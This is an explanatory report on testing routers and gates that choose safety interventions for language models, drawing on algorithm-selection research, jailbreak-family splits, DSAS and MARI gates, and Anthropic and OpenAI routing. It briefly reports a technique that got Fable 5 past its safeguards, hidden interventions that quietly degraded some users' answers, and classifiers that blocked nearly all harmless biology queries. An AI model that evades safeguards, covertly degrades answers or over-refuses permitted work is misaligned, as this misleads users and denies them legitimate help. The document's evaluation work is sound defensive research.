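Duplicates between the training and test data are the simplest way for a test to go wrong. SAT competitions often reuse formulas from earlier years, and 249 of the 1,143 formulas in the test by Nikolić and colleagues had appeared before. On industrial formulas, a version of their selector that copies the choice for the most similar training formula solved 160, compared with 147 for the best fixed solver. Without the repeats, it solved 80 and the fixed solver 82, and no other selector in the comparison beat the fixed solver either. Selection still helped a great deal on randomly generated formulas, none of which were repeats. The nine-neighbour version solved 390 of them and the fixed solver 84.

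Removing exact duplicates isn't enough if the test inputs still closely resemble the training inputs. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly in black-box optimization, where a program must find a function's lowest value using only the function's values at points it chooses. The standard collection has 24 functions, each with many instances that are mostly shifted or otherwise transformed copies. A tester can hold out either some instances of every function or whole functions.

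Petelin and Cenikj (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection*, showed how much this choice matters by deliberately testing features that should be useless. They trained models to rank five algorithms on 15 instances of each of 24 functions, then measured how often a model put a pair of algorithms in the wrong order. The poor features were arbitrary statistics of the function's values, such as the average sine of the values. Another model received only a label identifying the function each instance belonged to.

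| What the model used | Error with instances held out |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.50 |
| Average ranking, ignoring the instance | 0.30 |
| Arbitrary statistics | 0.13 |
| 85 standard features | 0.10 |
| The function's label | 0.05 |

When whole functions were held out of training, all of these except random order performed about equally. The standard features had mainly helped the model identify functions from its training data, and a label identified them better.

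A set of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) generated from 24 templates would have the same structure, with each template producing a family of similar prompts. A router could learn which intervention works on each template and score well on a random split, yet have no basis for choosing an intervention when an attacker writes a new template. Recognizing familiar families is still useful if they make up most of the traffic. A random split gives a fair estimate of performance on that traffic, but it shouldn't replace a test on new families.

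Tanabe compared five types of selector on 14 portfolios of optimization algorithms, holding out instances in one test and whole functions in the other. When instances were held out, the pairwise voting selector beat the best fixed solver on functions of five variables in all 31 runs for 11 of the 14 portfolios. When whole functions were held out, it won no runs for seven portfolios. Random splits gave results similar to those from held-out instances, and Tanabe recommends against both.

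The harder test also changed which designs did best. Pairwise voting generally did best on familiar functions, but selectors with one performance model per algorithm did best on unseen ones. For the pairwise selector, portfolios of two or four algorithms that included the strongest solver worked best on unseen functions. The 18-member portfolio had the best oracle but was among the worst to select from. Some selectors still beat the best fixed solver on unseen functions, particularly in a four-member portfolio whose best fixed solver was weak.

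Results from other groups are mostly discouraging. *A Survey of Features Used for Representing Black-box Single-objective Continuous Optimization* (2024) reports that selectors do well when the training and test problems are similar but fail on unseen ones. *On the Structural (Dis)Agreement of Landscape Representations in Black-Box Optimization* (2026) cites a comparison of several feature sets, some learned by neural networks, in which no selector beat the best fixed solver on problems unlike the training data.

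Cenikj, Tuba and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models*, tested selectors on practical problems. They trained each selector on one of four collections, two artificial and two taken from robot movement and drone path planning, and tested it on all four. On problems with six variables, most selectors gained nothing on a new collection over the algorithm that had done best in training. The main exception was a selector trained on one of the artificial collections, which gained as much as 0.8 on the drone problems, on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that gain may reflect how badly the baseline algorithm performed on the drone problems.

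When Cenikj and colleagues trained the selectors on a mixture of all four collections, every selector beat the baseline. This is encouraging for an operator who can gather varied training data, but the test problems came from the same four collections, so the result doesn't show that the selectors would work well on problems from a fifth.

### Features that the interventions ignore

A selector can also rely on a detail that correlates with the right choice in the training data but doesn't affect how the algorithms behave. Tanaka and colleagues built a test for this using two optimization algorithms that only compare points to see which has the lower function value. Stretching the function's values unevenly while keeping their order doesn't affect these algorithms, but it changes 23 of the 59 features that the selector's model uses.

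The model predicted how likely one algorithm was to beat the other. Its accuracy was measured by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. R² was 0.85 on ordinary test instances but 0.23 on stretched copies of them, even though stretching did not change the right answers. A model restricted to the 36 features that stretching does not affect scored 0.45 on both sets, so the extra features helped on the ordinary instances but hurt on the stretched ones.

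Adding stretched copies to the training data raised R² on stretched instances from at most 0.28 to at least 0.53 for the two affected feature sets, but lowered it by 0.06 to 0.11 on the original instances. None of the remedies, including this one, helped with new functions. With whole functions held out, R² was at most −0.16 in every condition, which is worse than predicting the average.

The equivalent test for an intervention router is to change the names, layout or phrasing of held-out prompts and see whether the selector's results get worse. Wording often affects a language model's output, so the changes may also alter how well each intervention works, and every intervention has to be run again on the altered prompts. If the interventions' relative scores stay the same but the selector's choices get worse, the selector was relying on the details that were changed.

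### A test protocol for an intervention router

1. **Group the inputs before splitting them.** Give each input a source, such as a dataset, a customer or a prompt template, and an attack or topic family. Paraphrases, translations, turns of one conversation and matched pairs belong in the same group. Search for near-duplicates across groups and merge any groups that share them.

2. **Lock away a test set made of whole groups.** With twelve attack families, the builder might reserve three and develop the router on the other nine. The reserved set should also contain ordinary traffic from sources that appear nowhere in training, or the test won't show how often the router disturbs harmless conversations.

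3. **Make every choice on the development groups.** Leave out one family at a time, train on the rest and test on the family left out. The choice of portfolio, steering strengths, features, scaling and selector type all belong inside this loop. Choosing the steering strengths on all nine families beforehand would let information about the held-out family leak into training. Repeat the exercise with whole sources held out, because a router can recognize a dataset's style as easily as a type of attack.

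4. **Freeze the baseline on the training data.** The best fixed intervention is the one that did best in training, with as much tuning as the router's members received. Picking it again on the test set would give the baseline the benefit of hindsight. It is still worth reporting the hindsight winner separately. If the router beats the frozen baseline but loses to that winner, much of its apparent gain may come from a baseline that travelled badly.

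5. **Train with several seeds.** Thirty is affordable for most selectors, because the replies are already scored and only the selector needs retraining. Report the median, the spread and the worst result. A builder who wants to deploy one particular seed should choose it on the development data.

6. **Count families when estimating uncertainty.** Inputs from one family tend to succeed or fail together. For 1,000 inputs in eight equal families, with a correlation of 0.2 between inputs in the same family, the usual formula for clustered samples gives 1,000 ÷ (1 + 124 × 0.2), or about 39 independent inputs. To get a realistic confidence interval, resample whole families instead of single inputs.

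7. **Run a random split as well.** Comparing its result with the one for held-out families shows how much the router depends on recognizing what it has seen. Then rerun the held-out prompts with altered wording.

8. **Open the locked test set once.** Fix the selector, the baseline, the measure of cost and the required gain beforehand. If the result leads to a redesign, that set has become development data and the new version needs a fresh one.

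When there are few families, splitting by family may underestimate the final router's performance, because each round of training leaves out a large share of the dangerous inputs, while the final router trains on all the development data. An operator who expects mostly familiar attacks can give more weight to the random split, but should still know how badly the router does on unfamiliar ones.

### Signs of overfitting

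| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost keeps falling as members are added, but held-out cost rises | The portfolio is too large for the data | Remove members, starting with near-duplicates |
| The router wins on random splits and loses on held-out families | It recognizes families | Add more families, and prefer features that measure risk directly |
| A selector that sees only the source label does as well as the full one | The other features may only identify the source | Test each feature group with sources held out |
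| Results vary widely between seeds | The choices depend on a few inputs or unstable trees | Average several selectors, or use a simpler one |
| Removing the five heaviest inputs changes many choices | A few costs dominate the training | Check those scores by hand and collect similar inputs |
| More tuning improves validation scores but not those on fresh data | The search has fitted the validation set | Stop tuning and compare fewer configurations |
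| Choices get worse after rewording that leaves the scores unchanged | The selector relies on surface details | Add reworded copies to the training data |

Another problem is a selector that nearly always picks the same member. Cenikj and colleagues found that models trained on a collection with one dominant algorithm typically just learned to favour it. Such a selector will look stable across seeds and splits, and it will perform about as well as the best fixed intervention. The builder should check the few inputs where it picks something else. If those choices don't improve performance on held-out families, the fixed intervention works just as well and doesn't need a router.

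## Running several interventions, or falling back to a default

A selector commits to one intervention before any reply exists. An operator can hedge that bet by running more than one intervention, or by applying a default whenever the selector is unsure. There are four common arrangements:

| Arrangement | What happens | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Members run one after another in a set order, each for a set time | A way to recognize success |
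| Parallel runs | Several members run at once, and the first or best result wins | A way to recognize success, and spare hardware |
| Cascade | A cheap member goes first, and the system escalates if the result isn't good enough | A way to recognize failure |
| Abstention | The selector chooses when it is confident and otherwise applies the default | A good measure of confidence, and a good default |

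### Schedules and parallel runs for solvers

Schedules work well for solvers because many of them either finish quickly or run for a very long time. Suppose solver A finishes 60% of formulas in 10 seconds and never finishes the rest, while solver B takes 400 seconds on every formula. Running A for 10 seconds and then B takes 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 410 = 170 seconds on average, which is less than half as long as B alone and requires no features or training. SATzilla's pre-solvers are a short schedule of this kind.

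A parallel portfolio runs every solver at once and stops when the first one finishes, so on ideal hardware it is as fast as the oracle. Kashgarani and Kotthoff (2021) point out in *Is Algorithm Selection Worth It?* that earlier research had only simulated this, using running times from solvers that ran alone. They measured how parallel portfolios perform on a real machine.

They took the 400 formulas from the main track of the 2018 SAT competition and dropped 19 whose features they couldn't compute within two hours. They ran all 39 solvers from that track on the other 381, with a limit of 5,000 seconds of processor time. The solvers ran one at a time, then 10, 20, 30 and 32 together on a machine with 32 cores. They also trained selectors on the results of the solo runs, and the better one used pairwise regression.

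| What runs | PAR10 in seconds | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's choice, alone | 9,256 | 0 |
| Selector's choice, alone | 12,588 | 0.40 |
| 10 solvers together | 13,062 | 0.46 |
| 20 solvers together | 17,099 | 0.94 |
| Best fixed solver, alone | 17,586 | 1 |
| 30 solvers together | 19,970 | 1.29 |
| 32 solvers together | 21,674 | 1.49 |

There were enough cores for every solver, but the solvers competed for memory and caches. The share of runs that timed out rose from 47% when solvers ran alone to 69% with ten running together and 86% with 32. Running 30 or more together did worse than running the best fixed solver alone.

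The comparison favors the parallel runs because it assumes they always include the fastest of the 39 solvers for each formula. The selector's lead over 20 or more solvers is large, but its lead over ten is less than 4%, which is close to a tie, and the paper doesn't report how long computing the features took.

Kashgarani and Kotthoff suggest selecting a few solvers to run in parallel, an approach nobody had yet tested on real shared hardware. One earlier hybrid they describe runs a small portfolio in parallel for a short time, then uses a selector only for problems that remain unsolved.

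An operator of a language model can send copies of a prompt to separate machines, so the replies don't have to slow each other down in this way. But generating five full replies still takes about five times the computation of one, which leaves less capacity for other users at busy times.

### Recognizing a good reply

Schedules, parallel runs and cascades suit SAT because a program can check a solution almost instantly by substituting its values into the formula. A claim that no solution exists needs a separate proof, which can be long, but a program can check the proof too. If one solver fails, the system moves on to the next.

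A program can similarly check some requirements on a language model, such as whether a reply stays under a word limit or whether the code in it passes a set of tests. For these requirements, trying interventions in turn may be simpler than training a selector. But judging whether a reply avoids flattery or responds well to a suicidal user requires a person, a classifier or another language model, any of which can be wrong.

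Even experts disagree about such replies. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to people in serious mental health situations. They agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. A checker that matches one clinician's verdicts 75% of the time may be about as good as a second clinician, but comparing it with those verdicts can't show that it is better.

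A fallible checker is also more likely to let a harmful reply through the more often the system retries. Suppose the checker misses 10% of harmful replies and wrongly rejects 5% of harmless ones, with independent errors on each attempt, and the model gives a harmful reply to a certain dangerous request 98% of the time. If the system tries once and refuses when the checker objects, a harmful reply reaches the user in 0.98 × 0.10 = 9.8% of cases. If it tries up to five times and sends the first reply that passes, the figure is about 39%.

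| Share of replies that are harmful | Harmful reply sent, one attempt | Harmful reply sent, up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 9% |
| 98% | 10% | 39% |

Each new attempt is another chance for a bad reply to pass the checker. If the checker always misses the same kind of bad reply, repeating one intervention adds less risk, but switching between interventions may still produce one that it misses.

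A cascade is safer when each step is more cautious than the one before. Suppose that in the 98% case, the system passes each rejected request to a model that gives a harmful reply 1% of the time. The total is then 9.8% + 0.883 × 1%, or about 11%, even if nothing checks the second reply. Nearly all of that comes from the first attempt. A selector that recognized the danger beforehand and sent the request straight to that model would reduce the total to 1%, so a good signal before answering reduces harm more here than a second try does.

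Solvers also have no side effects, whereas a model that can send emails or delete files may do damage before any checker examines the result. Five interventions running in parallel could send five emails. To prevent this, the operator would have to hold back every action until the system had chosen one run, which is practical only for tasks that a sandbox can simulate.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Adapter Representation Interventions via Energy Calibration*, use the model's own confidence in place of a checker. Their method, MARI, trains several adapters, which are small learned changes to the activations at one layer. During training, only the adapter that currently does best on an example learns from it, so the adapters come to specialize. For a new prompt, MARI tries every adapter in one batch and measures the entropy of the resulting predictions,

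H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability of each possible answer or next token. Low entropy means that the model strongly favours a few options. MARI picks the adapter with the lowest entropy and generates only one full reply.

On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Llama-3-8B scored 61.8% with several adapters and 45.8% with one. Trying all the adapters took about as long as using an existing method with a single learned change (43.5 and 43.6 milliseconds to the first token), and about twice as long as running the unmodified model (22.1 milliseconds).

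Confidence isn't correctness, however, and keeping the most confident answer cost Shihab and colleagues 11 points on school mathematics. Yu and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. If η is the share of inputs on which MARI picks the wrong adapter and L is the largest possible loss, then

average loss ≤ oracle's loss + L × η

because a wrong pick can't cost more than L. Several adapters are certain to beat one if the oracle's advantage over the single adapter exceeds L × η. With losses from 0 to 100 and an advantage of 5 points, that requires fewer than 5% wrong picks. The condition is stricter than necessary when most mistakes are mild, but safety failures can come close to the maximum.

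### Abstaining when the selector is unsure

An operator without a dependable checker can have the selector keep the default unless an alternative looks clearly better. The selector predicts how much each alternative would improve on the default and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction, for example from how much predictions vary across copies trained with different seeds. How clear the advantage must be depends on how harmful a wrong switch would be compared with a missed improvement.

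As with SATzilla's backup solver, the default has to suit the inputs that will reach it. Suppose a system prompt has an average loss of 3 across all traffic but 6 on the 15% of inputs where the selector has low confidence, while a hand-over has an average loss of 4 in both cases. The hand-over is then the better default, even though the prompt is the best fixed intervention. Low-confidence inputs, including new attacks, are often of kinds that were rare or absent in training, so the builder should include held-out attack families when comparing candidate defaults.

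### Gates that decide whether to steer

The simplest version of this choice is a gate, which either applies an intervention or leaves the model alone. For steering vectors, the idea goes back to conditional activation steering (CAST), from 2024. CAST steers only if the similarity between the model's activations on an input and a direction obtained from contrasting examples exceeds a threshold.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace this yes-or-no decision with a continuous one for every token. Their method, DSAS, changes the steering formula to

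h′ = h + g(h)αv

where g(h) is a number between 0 and 1. To train the gate g, they collect 32 sentences that show the unwanted behaviour and 32 neutral ones. At each layer they average the activations over each sentence and compress the result to five numbers. They then fit a logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs a probability, to tell the two groups apart. During generation, that probability sets the strength for each token. A reply can therefore start without steering and receive it only when the text turns toxic.

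The following table shows a classifier's toxicity scores, in percent, on prompts written to provoke toxic text. For each method, the team chose the setting with the lowest toxicity among those that kept losses in fluency and general knowledge within fixed limits.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Steering vectors on every token | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
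| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| Steering vectors with the DSAS gate | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

Adding the gate lowered toxicity in all three models. On Gemma, CAST did much worse than steering everything, but it left general knowledge almost unchanged, so it may have steered too little. CAST looks more competitive on the larger Qwen model. Its toxicity was 1.3 points higher than with the DSAS gate, but it scored 74.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 73.0% for the DSAS gate.

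An experiment with bananas as a harmless stand-in for toxic content shows how the gate keeps steering from disrupting unrelated text. The team built vectors to steer the model away from mentioning bananas, then gave it the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest. With steering on every token, the model wrote about creating an instance of a "User" class in a program. With the gate, it continued the story, even at twice the steering strength.

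If the gate learns nothing useful, its output stays around 0.5 and DSAS steers everything at about half strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues consider this an advantage because it amounts to ordinary steering. But an operator whose default is the unmodified model would want no steering in that case. DSAS can instead skip any layer where the classifier's accuracy is too low, as the team did in the banana experiment.

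When the gate and the steering were trained together without a penalty for changing neutral sentences, the gate learned to stay fully open on every input. Training a gate requires examples of inputs to leave alone as well as inputs to change.

MARI has a gate too, which falls back to the unmodified model. It works as follows:

1. Process the prompt normally and record the activations from the chosen layer onwards.
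2. Add a small test change at that layer and process the prompt again.
3. At each later layer, measure how far the activations have moved. The median of these distances is the "energy".
4. If the energy is above a threshold, apply the selected adapter. Otherwise, leave the model alone.

The test change comes from a separate module trained on the behaviour that MARI is meant to correct, and Yu and colleagues find that inputs suited to the intervention tend to amplify it more. On Llama-3-8B, removing the gate had these effects:

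| | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 28.7% | 65.9% | 85.1% |
| MARI without the gate | 65.2% | 57.5% | 86.0% |
| MARI with the gate | 61.8% | 66.6% | 86.6% |

The gate reduced truthfulness by 3.4 points and recovered 9.1 points of general knowledge. The refusal rate barely changed in any version, so these results are much stronger evidence about truthfulness than about safety.

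The threshold comes from a small set of inputs, some of which shouldn't trigger the intervention. The stated aim is to leave alone 90% of the inputs that shouldn't trigger it, but the printed formula puts the threshold at the tenth percentile of their energies, so the gate would intervene on 90% of them. An implementation needs the ninetieth percentile to meet the stated aim.

With the threshold fixed, the team tested the gate on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unlike the inputs used for calibration. Scores fell by 2.9 points when the target was to leave half of the unsuitable inputs alone, and didn't fall when the target was 90%. This suggests that the gate can limit harm to unfamiliar inputs that don't need correcting, but it doesn't test whether the gate opens for unfamiliar inputs that do.

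### Anthropic's hand-overs from Fable 5

Companies run the largest safety routers, and they publish much less about them than researchers do about gates. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's output to train a competitor). When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the system told the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

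Uncertain cases went to the weaker model by default. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block, and says this margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In biology, the classifier at first flagged almost every query.

In the first weeks, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model until 1 July. It returned with a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Handing a request to a second model protects against misuse only if that model is less able or less willing to help. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities, so handing it those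 requests would have removed little risk.

Fable 5 also launched with hidden interventions aimed at people using it to develop competing models. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's description, which lists prompt modification, steering vectors and light fine-tuning, and estimates that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively, and the user wouldn't know. Within days Anthropic apologized and replaced these interventions with visible hand-overs to Opus 4.8. In a statement Willison also quotes, it called the choice of hidden safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and explained that visible ones take longer to make robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones can target fewer requests.

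Later versions hand over less often. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Part of that drop comes from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. The number of interventions can therefore fall without the classifier getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. On its current support page, which covers Fable 5.2, Anthropic still tells users to expect "high fallback rates" on cybersecurity work.

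Some routers also use information from outside the conversation. Anthropic is adding account-level trust signals to the safeguards on its Opus models. For some cybersecurity and biology requests to GPT-5.6, OpenAI runs extra checks that depend partly on the account's recent activity. The user can wait for the checks or retry with a faster model that may be less capable, so the user makes part of the routing decision.

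### OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced a plan to switch distressed users to a reasoning model, whichever model they had chosen. It had begun testing this by the end of the month. On 3 October, it began sending these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, if the user was on a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update had made GPT-5 Instant as good as the reasoning model on these conversations.

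In algorithm selection terms, the oracle gap had closed, because the faster model now did as well as the slower one on the inputs the router was meant to catch. Sending those inputs to the slower model gained nothing. Routing still made sense for users of older models such as GPT-4o, but OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, along with both of the GPT-5 models it had been routing between.

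It is unclear whether any of this routing continues, though the release notes up to late May 2026 don't announce an end to it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a different approach and doesn't mention switching models. A model writes short notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT uses them in later conversations. A router that sees one message at a time would miss these earlier signs. On test cases where the risk emerged across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The summaries contain some errors, and their factual accuracy was rated 4.34 out of 5 on average.

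### What trigger rates leave out

None of these announcements gives an overall false-positive rate or miss rate for a router, and OpenAI's don't even say how often its router switched models. A trigger rate can't stand in for either. If π is the share of sessions that are truly dangerous, and r and f are the classifier's hit rate and false-switch rate, then

trigger rate = πr + (1 − π)f

When dangerous sessions are rare, a trigger rate below 5% means f is at most about 5% on average, although f could be far higher for biologists. The trigger rate is almost no help in estimating r, because a classifier that caught every dangerous session could have nearly the same trigger rate as one that caught none.

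Rare events also make false positives hard to avoid. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in every million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. In a million messages, a classifier that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce 450 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would still leave about 1,000 false flags. OpenAI compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

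Misses are even harder to measure. If the same classifier missed 10% of those 500 messages, about one in 20,000 of the messages it let through would be a miss. Finding 50 misses by random sampling would mean reviewing about a million messages. An operator can get an estimate with less work by reviewing more of the messages that scored just below the threshold and weighting them by how common they are. The operator can also feed known dangerous messages through the live system and count how many get past, though this measures misses only on the kinds of danger the operator thought to include.

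## How close selectors come to the oracle

The best solver selectors leave a little over a third of the oracle gap open, while the best language model routers leave about four fifths or more. A table that assigns one model to each type of task could achieve most of those routers' gain. Far fewer results exist for routers that choose between interventions, so these two fields are the best guide to what someone building one can expect.

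### The 2015 and 2017 competitions

Lindauer and colleagues report on two open competitions for selectors, each with eight entries from four research groups. The 2015 organizers asked for complete programs and trained them on 13 collections of problems, most from SAT. Each program could use up to 12 hours of processor time per collection. Its final score was its remaining gap, averaged over ten random splits of each collection and three measures: PAR10, the number of problems solved, and the time lost by not picking the fastest solver.

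In 2017 the entrants received the solvers' results for the training problems but only the features of the test problems, and they submitted their choices. The organizers used 11 collections, with at most two from any one field. Eight were new, and the organizers disguised the names of solvers and problems so that entrants couldn't easily recognize the rest. Three of the 11 measured solution quality instead of solving time.

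| Place | 2015 entry | Remaining gap | 2017 entry | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zilla | 0.37 | ASAP.v2 | 0.38 |
| 2 | Zillafolio | 0.37 | ASAP.v3 | 0.40 |
| 3 | AutoFolio | 0.39 | Sunny-fkvar | 0.43 |
| 4 | ASAP (random forest) | 0.42 | Sunny-autok | 0.57 |
| 5 | ASAP (nearest neighbours) | 0.42 | Zilla | 0.93 |
| 6 | Flexfolio-schedules | 0.44 | Zilla (with schedules) | 0.96 |
| 7 | Sunny | 0.48 | AS-RF | 2.10 |
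| 8 | Sunny (with pre-solver) | 0.48 | AS-ASL | 2.51 |

Both winners closed a little over 60% of the gap. Zilla, the successor to SATzilla, had a serious bug in 2017. A corrected version, submitted after the deadline but before the results came out, scored 0.57.

AS-RF and AS-ASL would have done much better by always running the best fixed solver. AS-RF came second on a collection of Bayesian network problems, with a remaining gap of 0.16, but its gap was 8.48 on one collection of maximum satisfiability problems, where the aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. The gap can't go below 0 but has no upper limit, so one bad collection can outweigh several good ones. Even without the maximum satisfiability collection, AS-RF's gap would have averaged about 1.5.

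The order of the top entries is weak evidence of which is best. In 2015, a test based on the entries' ranks found no significant difference between any two of them. In 2017, the top six didn't differ significantly from one another, although the worst entries were significantly worse. With only 11 to 13 collections, such a test can easily miss real differences. The 2017 winner also came first partly because of a lucky random seed.

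No entry did well on every collection. In 2015, Zilla's average rank was 1.4 on the SAT collections and 6.5 out of eight on the others. Knowing the best 2017 entry for each collection in advance could have reduced the remaining gap from 0.38 to 0.29.

Changing only the performance measure reversed the ranking of two selectors. Two of the 2017 collections used the same 100 constraint problems, the same eight solvers and the same features, but one scored running time and the other solution quality. Sunny-fkvar left 0.06 of the gap open on time and 0.89 on quality, while ASAP.v2 left 0.41 on time and 0.03 on quality. ASAP.v2's 0.03 came from the lucky seed, but Sunny-fkvar's results alone show a large difference. An operator who changes how a judge scores replies should therefore retest the router, even if the interventions and the traffic stay the same.

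The field made little measurable progress in two years. On the only collection that both competitions used, the best remaining gap was 0.27 in 2015 and 0.31 in 2017. Lindauer and colleagues point out that the 2017 collections were more varied and harder overall.

### Two collections where selection barely helped

The averages hide large differences between collections. In 2015 the best entry left 0.04 of the gap open on one set of randomly generated SAT formulas, but 0.77 on another, SAT12-RAND. Most entries did no better there than the best fixed solver, even though the oracle was 12 times as fast.

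Much of that speedup was probably luck, because most of the best solvers for these formulas rely heavily on random choices and the data contained only one run of each. Lindauer and colleagues advised against studying selection on SAT12-RAND and planned to remove it from the standard library of collections.

OPENML-WEKA-2017 was hard for a different reason. Selectors had to choose a machine-learning method for each of 105 datasets, and the oracle was only about 2% better than the best fixed method. Six of the eight entries closed at most 5% of this gap or did worse than the fixed method. AS-ASL had a remaining gap of 7.23, so it trailed the fixed method by about six times the oracle's lead over that method.

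Selectors can succeed even when the gap is small. The oracle's advantage was only about 4% on TTP-2016, a collection of combined routing and packing problems, yet the best entries closed 85% of that gap. TTP-2016 has 9,720 problems, more than 90 times as many as OPENML-WEKA-2017, and a selector probably needs a lot of data to learn such small differences.

A builder can check for both problems before training anything. Repeated runs would have exposed the luck in SAT12-RAND, and the break-even formula would have shown how few mistakes a selector could make on OPENML-WEKA-2017 and still break even.

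### Choosing a language model for each question

Earlier studies of language-model routers used different models, questions and scoring, which made their results hard to compare. Li and colleagues built LLMRouterBench to test routers under the same conditions. One part has 20 small models of seven to nine billion parameters and 11,480 questions from 15 datasets that cover mathematics, code, logic, knowledge and emotion recognition. For each of five random splits, the team trained each router on 70% of the questions and tested it on the rest.

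Higher scores are better here, so the subtractions in the remaining gap swap round. For the best router, Avengers, it is

(oracle − router) ÷ (oracle − best single model) = (91.64 − 71.94) ÷ (91.64 − 68.01) ≈ 0.83

| How the model is chosen | Average accuracy (%) | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 48.79 | 1.81 |
| RouterDC | 61.33 | 1.28 |
| Best single model | 68.01 | 1 |
| GraphRouter | 70.29 | 0.90 |
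| EmbedLLM | 71.24 | 0.86 |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.88 | 0.84 |
| Avengers | 71.94 | 0.83 |
| Best model for each dataset, in hindsight | 73.10 | 0.78 |
| Oracle | 91.64 | 0 |

Avengers is also one of the simplest routers in the table. It sorts the training questions into 64 clusters by their text embeddings and learns which models do well in each cluster, without training a neural network. MODEL-SAT trains about 14 billion parameters and gets almost the same result. The choice of embedding also made little difference. Switching Avengers to an encoder with 23 million parameters lowered its score by 0.9 points.

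Using the best model for each dataset would give a score of 73.10% (the row above the oracle), slightly more than any router. Li and colleagues infer that much of the routers' gain may come from telling broad domains apart, such as mathematics and code. The routers also pick up some finer differences. On one logic dataset, Avengers scored 61.5%, while the best single model for that dataset scored 58.3%.

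The results were similar for 13 larger models from 2025. GPT-5 was the best single model at 65.96%, the best router reached 68.58% and the oracle reached 85.66%, so the remaining gap was 0.87. OpenRouter's commercial router did about 25% worse than GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was one of the models it could choose.

Routing was more useful for saving money. The best router could match GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost by sending some questions to cheaper models. A router that chooses between system prompts or steering vectors can save much less, because these all run on the same model.

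*The Routing Plateau* reports a larger comparison. A team from Rice University and Amazon tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, with up to six text encoders per method. The five best methods on each benchmark differed by 0.22 points on average. A nearest-neighbour router averaged 76.95%, and the overall leader 77.01%. The team had the data to test many of the differences among the top five, and found none of those statistically significant.

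On these benchmarks, the oracle was 11.4 to 37.2 points better than the best single model and 10.6 to 29.4 points better than the best router. So where the gap between the best single model and the oracle was smallest, at least 93% of it remained with the best router (10.6 ÷ 11.4). Where that gap was largest, at most 79% remained (29.4 ÷ 37.2).

### Why the routers miss

Both teams trace much of the gap to questions that only a few models can answer. On 11.9% of the test questions in LLMRouterBench, at most three of the 20 models were right, and the best router missed about three quarters of these questions. Those misses account for roughly 9 percentage points, nearly half of the router's distance from the oracle.

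*The Routing Plateau* defines a hard question as one that at most three models, or at most 30% of a larger pool, answer correctly. Hard questions made up 8.5% to 43.2% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap between the routers and the oracle.

This is partly true by definition, since any selector will make more mistakes when most of its options are wrong. Comparing the routers with chance is more informative. On the team's own benchmark of nine models, a random pick would be right on 11% of the questions that one model can answer and 33% of those that three can. The nearest-neighbour router was right on 34% of hard questions, and the other routers did about as well. The routers therefore beat chance on these questions, by a wider margin if only one or two models could answer many of them, but they still missed about two thirds.

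The team's explanation is that routers learn which models are strong in general but little about which model suits a particular question. Two of their findings support this. The routers they examined chose the strongest model about as often on hard questions as on all questions, even though success on the hard ones was spread much more evenly across the models. On the nine-model benchmark, when one model was right and another wrong, the routers ranked the right one higher only 64% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

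The team increased the training set from 23,000 questions to 302,000, used a larger text encoder, and trained the encoder together with the router. These changes raised the average accuracy of eight routers by only 1.24 points, to 69.4%, which was still 13.27 points below the oracle. The nearest-neighbour router matched that average using the same data and the larger encoder, without training the encoder.

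The study proposes giving routers more than the question, such as the beginning of each model's answer. That might reveal difficulties that the question doesn't show. It would require running several models for every question, and the study doesn't test whether it works.

Routers with nearly equal accuracy can still make very different choices. The leading routers disagreed on as many as 70% of the questions in one benchmark, but two of them typically differed in accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. An operator who swaps one router for another with the same average score may therefore change which users get bad replies.

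### The two fields on one scale

| Source | What the selector chooses | Remaining gap of the best selector |
|---|---|---|
| Lindauer and colleagues, 2015 competition | Solvers | 0.37 |
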